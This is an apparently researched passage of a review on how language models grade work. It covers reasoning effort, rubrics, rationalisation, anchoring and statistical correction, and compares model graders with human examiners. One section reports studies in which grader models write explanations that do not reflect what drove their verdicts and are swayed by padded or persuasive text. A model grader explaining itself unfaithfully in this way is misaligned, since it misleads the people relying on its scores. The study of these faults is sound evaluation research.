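Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low and medium reasoning effort in their pass/fail experiment, in which all ten models had the official answers. Accuracy differed by 0.1 percentage points between the two settings, and the share of errors that were false passes differed by 2.3 points. Neither difference was significant. An average grader made about 21 errors in 600 verdicts, so 2.3 points is about half an error.

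Individual verdicts were less stable than these averages. Changing the effort altered 2.0% of all verdicts, or about 12 in 600, and 13.5% of those on the 47 answers where the graders disagreed most. Accuracy barely moved, so the changes must largely have cancelled out.

This null result may not generalise. The experiment had no condition without reasoning, since even the low-effort setting involved some. Most of the answers were also easy to judge with the key, since all 60 grader set-ups agreed on 429 of the 600. The reference verdicts came partly from the graders' own consensus, which could hide shared mistakes.

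The answer key is probably the most important of these conditions, because in Lin's experiment reasoning effort mattered again once the official answer was removed. Low effort therefore seems a sensible saving when the grader has a reliable key, but there is no good evidence for it without one.

### When reasoning makes graders more accurate

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared three small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. The models had to choose the better of two answers from RewardBench, a standard collection of pairs in which the better answer is known. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, judged correctly.

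| Kind of answer | No reasoning | Reasoning | No reasoning, with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 93.2 |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 |
| Reasoning problems | 77.1 | 96.1 | 78.5 |

Reasoning helped most when the grader had something to check or work out. For safety, a rubric helped much more than reasoning did, because the rubrics specified what a good refusal looks like and which harmless requests the model should not refuse. A grader can't reliably infer such a policy by reasoning alone. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below chance (50%) on hard chat and safety even with reasoning.

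Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found much the same across three collections of answer pairs. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. For safety and factual knowledge, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Their case studies suggest that reasoning helps when a grader needs to verify intermediate steps, is redundant when the better answer is obvious, and hurts when the grader brings in irrelevant considerations.

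That last problem matters for scoring because a grader that goes beyond the rubric can add marks as well as deduct them. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of each. Some models without special training inferred that a text gave practical guidance when it contained no explicit guidance, which would earn it undeserved credit. Others focused on a remark that some work was incremental and overlooked explicit statements about what was new. Reasoning still helped on balance. When the researchers removed a trained grader's reasoning step, its performance dropped by 0.25 on a task about novelty, but by 0.05 or less on the three other tasks.

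Short visible reasons can help a weak model too. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) had two models write a brief rationale before the answer, with hidden reasoning switched off. A measure of one systematic confusion fell from 56.0 to 15.2 percentage points for a small Gemma model. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at 2.2 points or less, so a rationale had almost no such errors to remove. The two Gemma runs used slightly different software, and the task was classification, so this is only indirect evidence about grading.

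Reasons may also help train a grader. In *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025), a model trained on ratings alone did slightly worse overall than before training, and worse than a model trained on both ratings and the reasoning behind them.

### Consistency

Another way to judge a grader is to check its consistency. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had models compare every pair twice, once in each order, to see whether they chose the same answer both times.

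OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became somewhat more consistent as its reasoning effort rose from low to high. Having models write an explanation before the verdict helped when the answers clearly differed in quality, but the effect was mixed when the answers were close. Some of the best models then did as well or slightly better without an explanation.

A fixed standard helped more than extra reasoning. When the grader first wrote a rubric for each question and then used it for every pair of answers, contradictions between the two answer orders fell by 16.1%. Without a rubric, a model may stress brevity in one comparison and detail in the next, and write plausible reasons both times.

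Adding debate can make verdicts worse. Feng and colleagues also tested having several copies of a model debate the answers in different roles, such as critic and scientist. With a small Qwen3 model, the share of contradictory verdicts on the easier pairs rose from 12.9% to 33.4%. A larger Qwen3 model also did worse on the easier pairs but improved on the harder ones.

None of this measures inflation, since a grader that gave every essay full marks would never contradict itself.

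### Rationalisation

Even an accurate grader may write reasons that had nothing to do with its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) looked for this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* by changing the labels on summaries, which should not affect the verdict. For most of their tests, a language model wrote two paraphrased summaries of the same document, so neither was really better. One was labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older summarising software. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then chose the better summary or declared a tie, and explained their choice.

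The models saw the pairs without labels, with the labels, with the labels swapped, and with an official-looking badge that carried no information. In a further test, the models gave a verdict after seeing swapped labels. Tapwal and colleagues then corrected the labels and checked whether the verdict changed.

They compared three procedures:

- **Direct verdict:** the model chooses a summary and adds a short explanation.
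- **Criteria:** the prompt tells the model to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- **Locked evidence:** the model first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and gives no verdict. It may not change the notes afterwards. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and the total decides the verdict.

The table shows the range across the five models. For the last two columns, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant but fluent text.

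| Procedure | Ties without labels | Verdict changed after correction | Verdicts moved to the padded summary | Explanations that echoed the padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | about 0% | 76–85% | 4–11% | 30–55% |
| Criteria | 71–84% | 76–82% | 9–14% | 48–70% |
| Locked evidence | 82–94% | 5–22% | 0–2% | 15–26% |

With locked evidence, the models changed far fewer verdicts when the labels changed. Some of this improvement follows from the design, because a model that isn't allowed to add new evidence has little basis for a new verdict. Ties may also have contributed, since a model that rates nearly every pair equal has fewer preferences to reverse. But ties can't fully explain the improvement, because the criteria procedure also produced many ties, yet its verdicts changed about as often as direct ones.

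A high rate of changed verdicts doesn't prove that the first verdict depended on the label. With the direct procedure, swapping the labels barely moved verdicts toward the summary the labels favoured, yet about four fifths of the verdicts changed after the correction. The models may have treated the correction itself as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

The clearest evidence of rationalisation comes from pairs where swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged but could still change the explanation. For Mistral 7B, about 43% of the explanations for these pairs leaned toward the language of the label, compared with 25% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B and 10% or less for the other three models. A text-comparison program classified the explanations, and no human readers checked the results.

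#### Why criteria made padding more effective

The models were more susceptible to padding when they considered criteria than when they only gave a verdict. The pattern was similar for a confident tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that such cues earn extra credit on criteria like fluency. Padding can also look like completeness, so a list of criteria gives a model more opportunities to reward it and respectable-sounding reasons for doing so.

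The order of the output may have affected the results. Tapwal and colleagues say that in the criteria procedure the model writes its notes before the verdict, but the prompt they print asks for the verdict before the explanation. The models may therefore have applied the criteria without first writing about them, in which case this is not a fair test of reason-first grading.

Jayarao and colleagues found the opposite effect with hidden reasoning. When they padded the worse of two answers, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave consistent verdicts 73.9% of the time without reasoning and 83.5% with it. That model had learned to reason during training, whereas Tapwal's older models were only told to use criteria. But when the prompt attributed an answer to a well-known chatbot or a human expert, reasoning lowered consistency on the hard chat pairs from 85.7% to 83.7%.

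#### Would locked evidence reduce inflation?

Tapwal and colleagues did not measure score inflation, which is the main limitation here. They studied only choices between two summaries, and all five models were small. They also report no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds.

Locked evidence could increase or reduce score inflation when a model grades single essays. Quoting the essay for each criterion should make it harder for the model to credit something that isn't there, but a fault that the model leaves out of its notes can no longer lower the score. An experimenter could measure the net effect by grading the same essays with and without locked evidence and comparing both averages with human marks.

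Notes also help only if they are right. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), researchers added a plausible explanation to an answer about an image and kept the image, question and answer the same. The explanations changed the graders' verdicts, and ordinary ones had about as much effect on average as deliberately persuasive ones. The graders didn't write these explanations, but when a grader writes its own reasons before scoring, the score depends on those reasons too, so mistakes in them can make it less accurate.

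### A missing provision in a Thai bar exam

A grader that finds every fault and reports it honestly can still give a score that is too high or too low, because someone has to decide how many marks to deduct for each fault. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) provides an unusually clear example. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from a mock bar exam. All of them had the question, the official answer and the official grading regulation.

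In one question, a company has replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette has not yet published it. Two of the former directors buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. The answer is that the seller can demand the money from the company, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects a seller who acted in good faith.

One candidate reached the right conclusion and wrote that the law protects the seller, but never cited Section 1023/1. The examiners gave this answer 1, 7 and 8 points out of 10. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro each gave it 5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 6. All three models named the missing section in their justifications, and the examiners also noticed the omission.

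The graders therefore agreed about the fault but disagreed about how many points to deduct for it. Under the regulation, an answer with a correct conclusion receives 0–1 points for unusable reasoning, 2–5 for somewhat acceptable reasoning, 5–6 for acceptable, 7–8 for good and 9–10 for very good. The regulation does not specify which category applies when the decisive provision is missing. The first examiner considered the omission fatal, the other two gave credit for the idea behind the provision, and the models' scores fell in the category in between.

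Two other answers had the same gap. The table adds two smaller models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano.

| Grader | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

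Mini wrote in its justifications that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete, but still gave a high score because the conclusion was correct. Nano named a missing provision and gave the second answer 1 point, while Mini gave it 8. A reader could not have predicted these scores from the criticisms alone.

A model can also give good reasons for its grades while using the scale badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote coherent legal analyses of all 15 answers, but every score it gave was either 3.5 or 7.5.

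The prompt asked for the score before the justification, but reversing the order would not have supplied the missing rule, and the human examiners disagreed as well. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found good agreement where the regulation was clear. Without the three disputed answers, Krippendorff's alpha, an index of agreement that equals 1 when graders agree perfectly, was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the three large models.

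A rubric could settle the matter with a sentence such as "an answer that omits the decisive provision earns at most 6 points". More graders would not have settled it, because the regulation permits both readings. Of the 26 models, 22 gave the three disputed answers an average of 5 or more, and none consistently shared the strict examiner's view, but their agreement does not prove that the strict examiner was wrong.

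Whether the models inflated the first answer's score depends on which examiners they are compared with. Their scores were 4.5 to 5 points higher than Examiner A's and 1.5 to 2 points lower than the average of the other two examiners' scores. Compared with the average of all three, 5.3, the models look almost perfectly accurate, but no examiner gave a score close to 5.3.

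## Scored examples, grader training and exposure to earlier scores

Exam boards try to settle disagreements like the one between the Thai examiners before live marking begins. A rubric can't cover every case, so the boards show their markers real answers with agreed scores. A prompt can include scored answers for a model grader too, but badly chosen ones can raise or lower the grader's scores.

### How exam boards prepare their markers

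For GCSEs and A levels, the main school exams in England, the preparation goes roughly like this:

1. A few days after the exam, the senior examiners all mark the same set of scripts to make sure they share a standard, as the exam board OCR explains.
2. The principal examiner chooses training answers that show different levels of performance and illustrate particular points in the mark scheme, according to Pearson's *Quality of marking*.
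3. The other markers look at papers alongside a provisional mark scheme. The government report *Online standardisation* calls this the familiarisation phase.
4. In the practice phase, they mark answers with access to the agreed mark, the reasons for it and notes showing where the answer earned its marks. A team leader gives each marker feedback.
5. In the qualification phase, each marker has to mark a sample of real answers to the required standard. Only those who succeed go on to live marking.

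The discussion can also improve the rubric. At Pearson, the principal examiner uses the markers' feedback to finalise the mark scheme within 24 hours of these sessions. In the Thai exam, someone could have added a rule for the missing provision at this stage.

The agreed mark is still only a consensus. *Exam marking* (2018), from England's exams regulator Ofqual, describes it as the mark all the senior examiners consider most appropriate, with a stated tolerance around it. If the senior examiners are too generous, markers have to be equally generous to qualify. The procedure therefore protects better against differences between markers than against inflation they all share.

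Examiners interviewed for Ofqual's *Quality of Marking Qualitative Research Study* (2014) were strongly concerned about the move from face-to-face meetings to online preparation, especially for long answers that call for judgement. Perhaps they felt that reading the reasons for a mark could not replace arguing about it.

### Frame-of-reference training

Employers can train managers in much the same way. In frame-of-reference training, raters first learn what each aspect of performance means and which behaviour belongs to it. They then rate an example employee and justify their ratings. Finally, the trainer gives the correct ratings and the group discusses how their own ratings differed.

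*Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) compares the two main estimates of how much rater training improves accuracy. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, found an improvement of 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) found an improvement of 0.50. The second estimate deserves more weight because it draws on over four times as many studies. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and 69% by the second.

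Neither figure measures how much the training reduces leniency. Roch and colleagues found that some measures of accuracy improved more than others. One of the most improved was Borman's differential accuracy, a correlation between a rater's scores and expert scores that does not measure leniency.

In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to training in accurate rating, training about rating errors, both or neither, then had them rate videotaped performances. The accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient.

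### Why warnings about leniency can backfire

Rater error training teaches people about common mistakes, such as leniency, halo and bunching scores in the middle. In Pulakos's experiment, it reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. Adding it to the accuracy training made ratings less accurate. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, also found that training reduced halo without improving accuracy.

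Suppose three employees deserve 5, 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale, and a manager gives them exactly those ratings. After a warning that high ratings are a sign of leniency, the manager gives 4, 5 and 6 instead. The ratings now look stricter, but all three are too low, because the warning taught the manager which ratings look suspicious and not what level of performance each rating stands for.

Ratings that look suspicious are often accurate. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of 0.05 between the usual measures of halo, leniency and restricted range and measures of accuracy. An organisation that judges its training by whether average ratings fall may therefore be rewarding training that lowers ratings without making them more accurate.

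Warnings may do less harm when raters also learn the standard. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested several kinds of training on 85 students and 42 employees. People who learned about rating errors knew more about biases afterwards, but people who took a combined course on errors, performance standards and observation gave the ratings of task performance closest to the experts'. This seems to conflict with Pulakos's result for combined training, although the student groups had only 15 to 19 members each.

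### What training does to severity

Language testers often say that training makes each rater more consistent but leaves differences in severity between raters. The evidence fits this view but doesn't prove it. The German language examiners Eckes studied still differed widely in severity after extensive training. The three instructors in *Analyzing rater severity in a freshman composition course* also differed in severity, although each used the rubric consistently without a training session before marking.

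*Gathering evidence on e-rubrics* (Erguvan and Aksu Dunya, 2021) studied six instructors at the same university, where the department held standardisation workshops. One was more lenient than the others, one was more severe, and one used the rubric inconsistently. Neither Kuwaiti study compared the same raters before and after training, so neither can separate training's effect on consistency from its effect on severity. Some trained raters, like the pairs in Sunkavalli's American essay data, are nearly equally severe.

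Clinical exams provide better comparisons of trained and untrained examiners. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of exams in which students perform a clinical task in front of an examiner. The results were mixed, but several studies found that training made examiners stricter.

In one study, 21 physicians scored videos of 242 medical students. Some of the physicians had first attended a 90-minute workshop where they scored and discussed four example performances. They were stricter than the untrained physicians, but their scores were no closer to those set by an expert panel. In another study, trained examiners gave lower marks and fewer passes, but the study had no benchmark for judging whether the lower marks were better.

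In 2026 Yeates and colleagues published a randomised trial with 171 examiners from 12 medical schools. One group had a 35-minute training session in which they watched an excellent and a borderline performance, received the agreed scores with explanations, and discussed them. The training did not improve overall accuracy, but it made scores for a borderline performance more accurate and brought examiners with unusual standards closer to the rest. Both improvements were secondary results, but they matter for inflation because a small error in scoring a borderline performance can turn a fail into a pass.

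Sixteen examiners in a related study explained how they had used such videos. Some dismissed the agreed score when they found the reasons for it unconvincing. Those who knew the score before watching tended to engage less with the performance, which is a good reason to have markers score practice answers before they see the agreed marks.

### Anchor responses in a prompt

A prompt can include anchor responses, which are real answers with agreed scores. Engineers call this few-shot prompting, and they call prompting without examples zero-shot. The examples can show the boundaries between score levels. For instance, they helped GPT-5 recognise more of the clock drawings that deserved full marks.

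The choice of examples can also shift the average score. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* tested Llama models on answers from the multiple mini interview, a series of short interviews often used to select medical students. The models already tended to give scores that were too high, and high-scoring examples reinforced this. Low-scoring examples didn't solve the problem, because they didn't show the models what a very good answer looked like.

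The best set contained one low, one medium and one high example. On one interview question, it raised average QWK from 0.215 to 0.363, which is still poor agreement. Agreement fell with four or five examples, and the model's scores followed the last example's score. A prompt that ends with a top-scoring answer could therefore inflate every score.

*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) used a procedure much like the practice phase for human markers. The model graded a sample essay, was given the correct grade and moved on to the next sample. Choosing samples that resembled the essay to be graded did not help, because very good or very bad samples often pulled the essay's grade towards their own grades. Using a fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay as the samples stopped this.

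Each sample essay in that set had the same grade on all four dimensions, which might teach a model to give uniform grades and so create a halo effect. A sample with strong language and weak content would show that grades can differ across dimensions.

When Li, Dou and colleagues used a model to grade a financial advice assistant, adding a single example of a 4-point answer changed the scores of unrelated answers. This led them to run their experiments on scoring prompts.

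### Explaining why an answer earned its score

If a scored example has no explanation, the model must infer the reason for the score. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, tested prompts that also explain the score. Evidence-centred design is a method for building exams in which designers decide in advance what they want to claim about a student, what would count as evidence for the claim, and which task would produce that evidence.

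Xiong and colleagues applied the method to a prompt for grading stories by American pupils in grades 6 to 8, on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompt defines the skill and includes the writing task and the rubric. The model must find evidence before it chooses a score, and must also check whether something else, such as copying or length, could explain that evidence. The version with examples adds five anchor responses, one for each score, each with the evidence in its text and the reason the rubric gives it that score.

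GPT-OSS-120B scored 500 stories from each of three grades with six prompts. The table shows how often its score exactly matched the human score, averaged over the grades, with the range of QWK in brackets.

| Kind of prompt | Ordinary version | Evidence-centred version |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.9% (0.63–0.64) | 53.5% (0.68–0.73) |
| Scored examples | 48.3% (0.69–0.71) | 69.9% (0.81–0.89) |
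| Step-by-step reasoning | 41.4% (0.50–0.55) | 50.9% (0.62–0.67) |

Adding examples raised exact agreement by about two percentage points in the ordinary prompt and by about sixteen in the evidence-centred one. Examples with explanations therefore seem far more useful than examples with only scores. But Xiong and colleagues also credit the evidence-centred method with guiding which examples to choose, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference. Two human raters gave the same score to about 91% of the stories, and agreement was considerably lower with even the best prompt.

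All six prompts led the model to give too many 2s. The ordinary prompt with step-by-step reasoning gave a 2 to about 59% of the stories, the largest share of any prompt, while humans gave a 2 to 20%. With the ordinary prompts, more stories that deserved a 0 got a 1 than a 0, and more stories that deserved a 3 or 4 got a 2 than the right score. This compression inflated the scores of the weakest stories. The evidence-centred prompt with examples came closest to the human distribution. The experiment used one model and one kind of writing, so other graders may gain less.

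### The score attached to a reference answer

A reference answer usually represents full marks, but a prompt can also include answers labeled with lower scores, such as 2 or 3. Li, Dou and colleagues tested example answers at every score on a 1-to-5 scale. Their two largest collections already had reference answers worth a 5. For the lower scores, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing answers to fit each score's description and checking that they fit.

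When the reference answer had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the answers they graded scores close to that one. A reference answer with a score of 4 could therefore inflate the scores of weak answers, and one with a score of 2 could lower the scores of strong answers. A reference answer with a score of 5 did not have this effect, and using one consistently produced some of the highest correlations with human scores.

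Adding a full-mark reference answer to the prompt still changed between 35% and 49% of scores, depending on the model and the collection. Many of these changes must have been improvements, since the ranking improved, but it is unclear whether the average score also moved closer to the human average.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the score attached to the reference answer, because answers scored 2 and 5 also differ in quality. The score itself might influence the model's grades, or a poor answer might be less useful for comparison. Attaching different scores to the same reference answer would separate these explanations.

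### Showing a model grader an earlier score

Some systems have a model grade a draft, send it back for revision if the score is too low, and have a model grade the new version. The old score often stays in the prompt. In people, an earlier number can pull later estimates towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

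In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether an earlier score affects model graders. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the lowest acceptable score. The texts included summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, and GPT-5.2 had written them to be competent but not exceptional.

Each model graded the same texts under three conditions. The first prompt included no history, the second described the text as a revision, and the third added an attempt number and an earlier score drawn at random from 0 to just under 4. Since the texts were identical, there was no good reason for their scores to change. The table compares the third condition with the first.

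| Model grader | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The average drop was about a quarter of a point, or 5% of the scale. It was clear for most models, tiny for Llama 3.3 70B and undetectable for Llama 3.1 8B, whose apparent rise in acceptance could be due to chance. Model size doesn't explain these differences, since the smallest Llama model's scores changed much more than those of the two larger ones. The effect was weak for code reviews, at −0.05 points, compared with about −0.3 for the other kinds of text.

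It isn't clear whether the models reacted to the earlier score itself or to being told that someone had rejected the work. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also saw an earlier score. It made almost no difference whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on one summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score. The attempt number may also have had an effect, because it always appeared with the earlier score.

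Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on that summary. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the history left the drop about the same, at 0.46 points instead of 0.43. Having it analyse each criterion first increased the drop to 0.63. Both instructions also raised the score when there was no history, from 4.25 to about 4.5. As with human raters, an instruction meant to remove a bias can instead shift scores overall.

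None of this shows inflation directly, because all the earlier scores were below the acceptance threshold. The experiment imitated a system in which accepted work doesn't come back for revision. A high earlier score should raise later scores if the size of the number matters, but it might have no effect if the models were reacting only to a rejection. No experiment on rubric scoring seems to have tested this.

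In a second experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 labelled 219 business messages as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. People had judged every message to be one of the last two. When the prompt included a randomly chosen wrong label as the earlier verdict, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages that GPT-4.1 had labelled correctly without an earlier verdict, it now gave 17 the wrong label shown in the prompt.

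Roughly 160 of the 219 wrong labels were too lenient, including all of those for the 100 prohibited messages and about half of those for the 119 drifting messages. At least one of the 17 changes was probably towards leniency, but the published results don't separate changes towards leniency from changes towards severity. In this task, unlike the summary task, telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the history prevented the average loss of accuracy.

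A direct test would show graders the same 20 texts with earlier scores of 4 to 5 and, as a control, with an irrelevant number in the same place. Meanwhile, it is safest to leave earlier scores out of the prompt, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend.

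## Checking graders against human scores and correcting them

Answers with agreed scores can help prepare a grader and later show how far off its scores are. Trained people and the model grader score the same sample of essays, and the difference between the two sets of scores gives a rule for converting the rest of the model's scores. This is called calibration. Measurement specialists call it equating when the aim is to put two sets of scores on one scale.

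### Three ways to convert scores

A mean offset subtracts the grader's average leniency from every score. If $\bar S$ is the grader's average on the sample and $\bar R$ the reference average, a score $S$ becomes

$$S' = S - (\bar S - \bar R)$$

Linear equating matches the spread as well as the average. With $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_R$ as the two standard deviations,

$$S' = \bar R + \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}(S - \bar S)$$

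Equipercentile mapping does without a straight line. It finds the share of the grader's scores at or below $S$, written $F_S(S)$, and replaces $S$ with the reference score that has the same share at or below it:

$$S' = F_R^{-1}(F_S(S))$$

For example, the compressed version of grader B gave 10 to 14 marks to five essays worth 4 to 12. The pass mark is 10.

| Essay | Reference | Grader B | After mean offset | After linear equating |
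|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 12 |

The offset corrects the average, but the weakest essay is still two marks too high, the strongest is two too low, and essay 4 now fails. The offset moves every score by the same amount, so it can't widen the gap between weak and strong essays. Linear equating doubles the distances between the scores and matches every human score.

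Linear equating cannot fully correct a grader that compresses one end of the scale more than the other. Suppose the grader gives the same essays 8, 12, 14, 15 and 16. These marks have the same standard deviation as the reference scores, so linear equating only subtracts five and returns 3, 7, 9, 10 and 11. Equipercentile mapping matches marks to reference scores by rank, which recovers 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12.

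Both of these graders put the essays in the right order. If a grader ranks a weak essay above a strong one, none of the three methods can correct the order.

### What correction achieved on real essays

Sunkavalli tried all three corrections on the Brazilian essays. In each of 200 random splits, he estimated each correction from a small set of human-scored essays and applied it to 400 others. The table shows the results when the small set had 100 essays. The typical error is the root-mean-square error in points out of 1,000, averaged over the twelve model graders. The last two columns show the share of all essays that Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the most severe models, wrongly failed or passed with a passing score of 600.

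| Correction | Typical error | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile mapping | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Ten scored essays were enough for most of the gain, with the offset cutting the typical error to 167. The difference between the offset and the linear correction is too small to be sure it is real.

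For Nova Lite, the offset reduced wrong verdicts from 57% of essays to 26%, but it also changed the grader from severe to slightly generous. After the correction, false passes exceeded false fails by six percentage points, even though the average score was about right. This is probably due to compression, the bunching of scores around the average. More than half of the essays deserved to pass, so bunched scores mostly land above the cutscore. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve models should make pass/fail decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

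He attributes the poor result of equipercentile mapping to overfitting, meaning that the mapping followed quirks of the 100 sample essays. The low correlation between model and human scores seems a better explanation. If a correction gives the model's scores the same average and spread as the human scores, and the two correlate at $r$, the typical error is

$$\sigma_R\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

Sunkavalli's figures imply a human standard deviation of about 180 points and an average correlation of about 0.515. The formula then gives 177 points, almost exactly his result. The regression line, which is the straight line with the smallest squared error, has a typical error of $\sigma_R\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or 154 points. That matches his result for linear equating, so he apparently fitted a regression line instead of matching the spreads.

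Regression gets its smaller error by pulling every score towards the average. The corrected scores have a standard deviation of $r\sigma_R$, about 93 points, which is half that of the human scores. Each corrected score has the smallest expected error for that essay, but weak essays tend to score too high and strong ones too low. Equipercentile mapping keeps the full spread and gets the overall pass rate right (14% false passes and 14% false fails), but makes larger errors for individual students. At a correlation near 0.5, a grader's user has to choose between smaller individual errors and an accurate spread and pass rate.

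### Correcting yes/no verdicts

For yes/no criteria, one can run the earlier formula for the expected total backwards. With $a$ as the false-credit rate and $b$ as the false-denial rate, the true share of criteria met is

$$s = \frac{\text{observed share} - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.05$, the correction changes an observed share of 0.35 to 0.15/0.75, or 0.20, the true share in the earlier example. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

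To estimate the error rates, people check a sample of the grader's verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. In a sample of 164 pairs, the model labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar and missed 9 of 70 similar ones, so $a$ is 0.032 and $b$ is 0.129. If the model then labels 10% of a large collection as similar, the corrected share is 8.1%.

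The formula corrects averages over many verdicts, not the scores of individual papers. For example, a paper that gets credit for one criterion out of ten would have a corrected share of −0.13, but a share can't be negative.

Averages can also be inaccurate, because dividing by $1-a-b$ magnifies every error in the numerator. An error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes 1.3 points when the divisor is 0.75 and ten points when it is 0.10. Lee and colleagues give an example with $a = 0.30$, $b = 0.10$ and 30% of answers accepted, where they need about 200 human-checked answers to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten points.

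The method fails for a grader that never flags a defect, because the formula then estimates that there are zero or fewer. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model grader that checked the work of AI agents carrying out transactions. A grader that flagged nothing would have produced that estimate even though human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

### Error rates from one group can mislead on another

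The correction still works when the share of good answers changes, as Lee and colleagues show, but only if the error rates stay the same. Suppose two classes each meet 20% of the criteria, and a school measures $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.05$ on the first. The second class writes more fluently, which leads the grader to credit 40% of its unmet criteria.

| | True share | Observed share | Share after correction |
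|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Second class | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The correction brings the second class closer to the truth, but it widens the false gap between the classes from 16 points to 21 because the formula divides the gap by 0.75.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a public test with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but it appeared 12.7 points lower in one model grader's raw verdicts and 11.5 points lower in another's. A correction that used the same error rates for Gemma and Qwen widened these false gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference.

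The graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers, for which $1-a-b$ was only 0.09 with one grader and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Estimating separate error rates for each model didn't fix the formula, and one interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A different method, which starts from the human verdicts on a sample and uses the grader only to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by about nine points.

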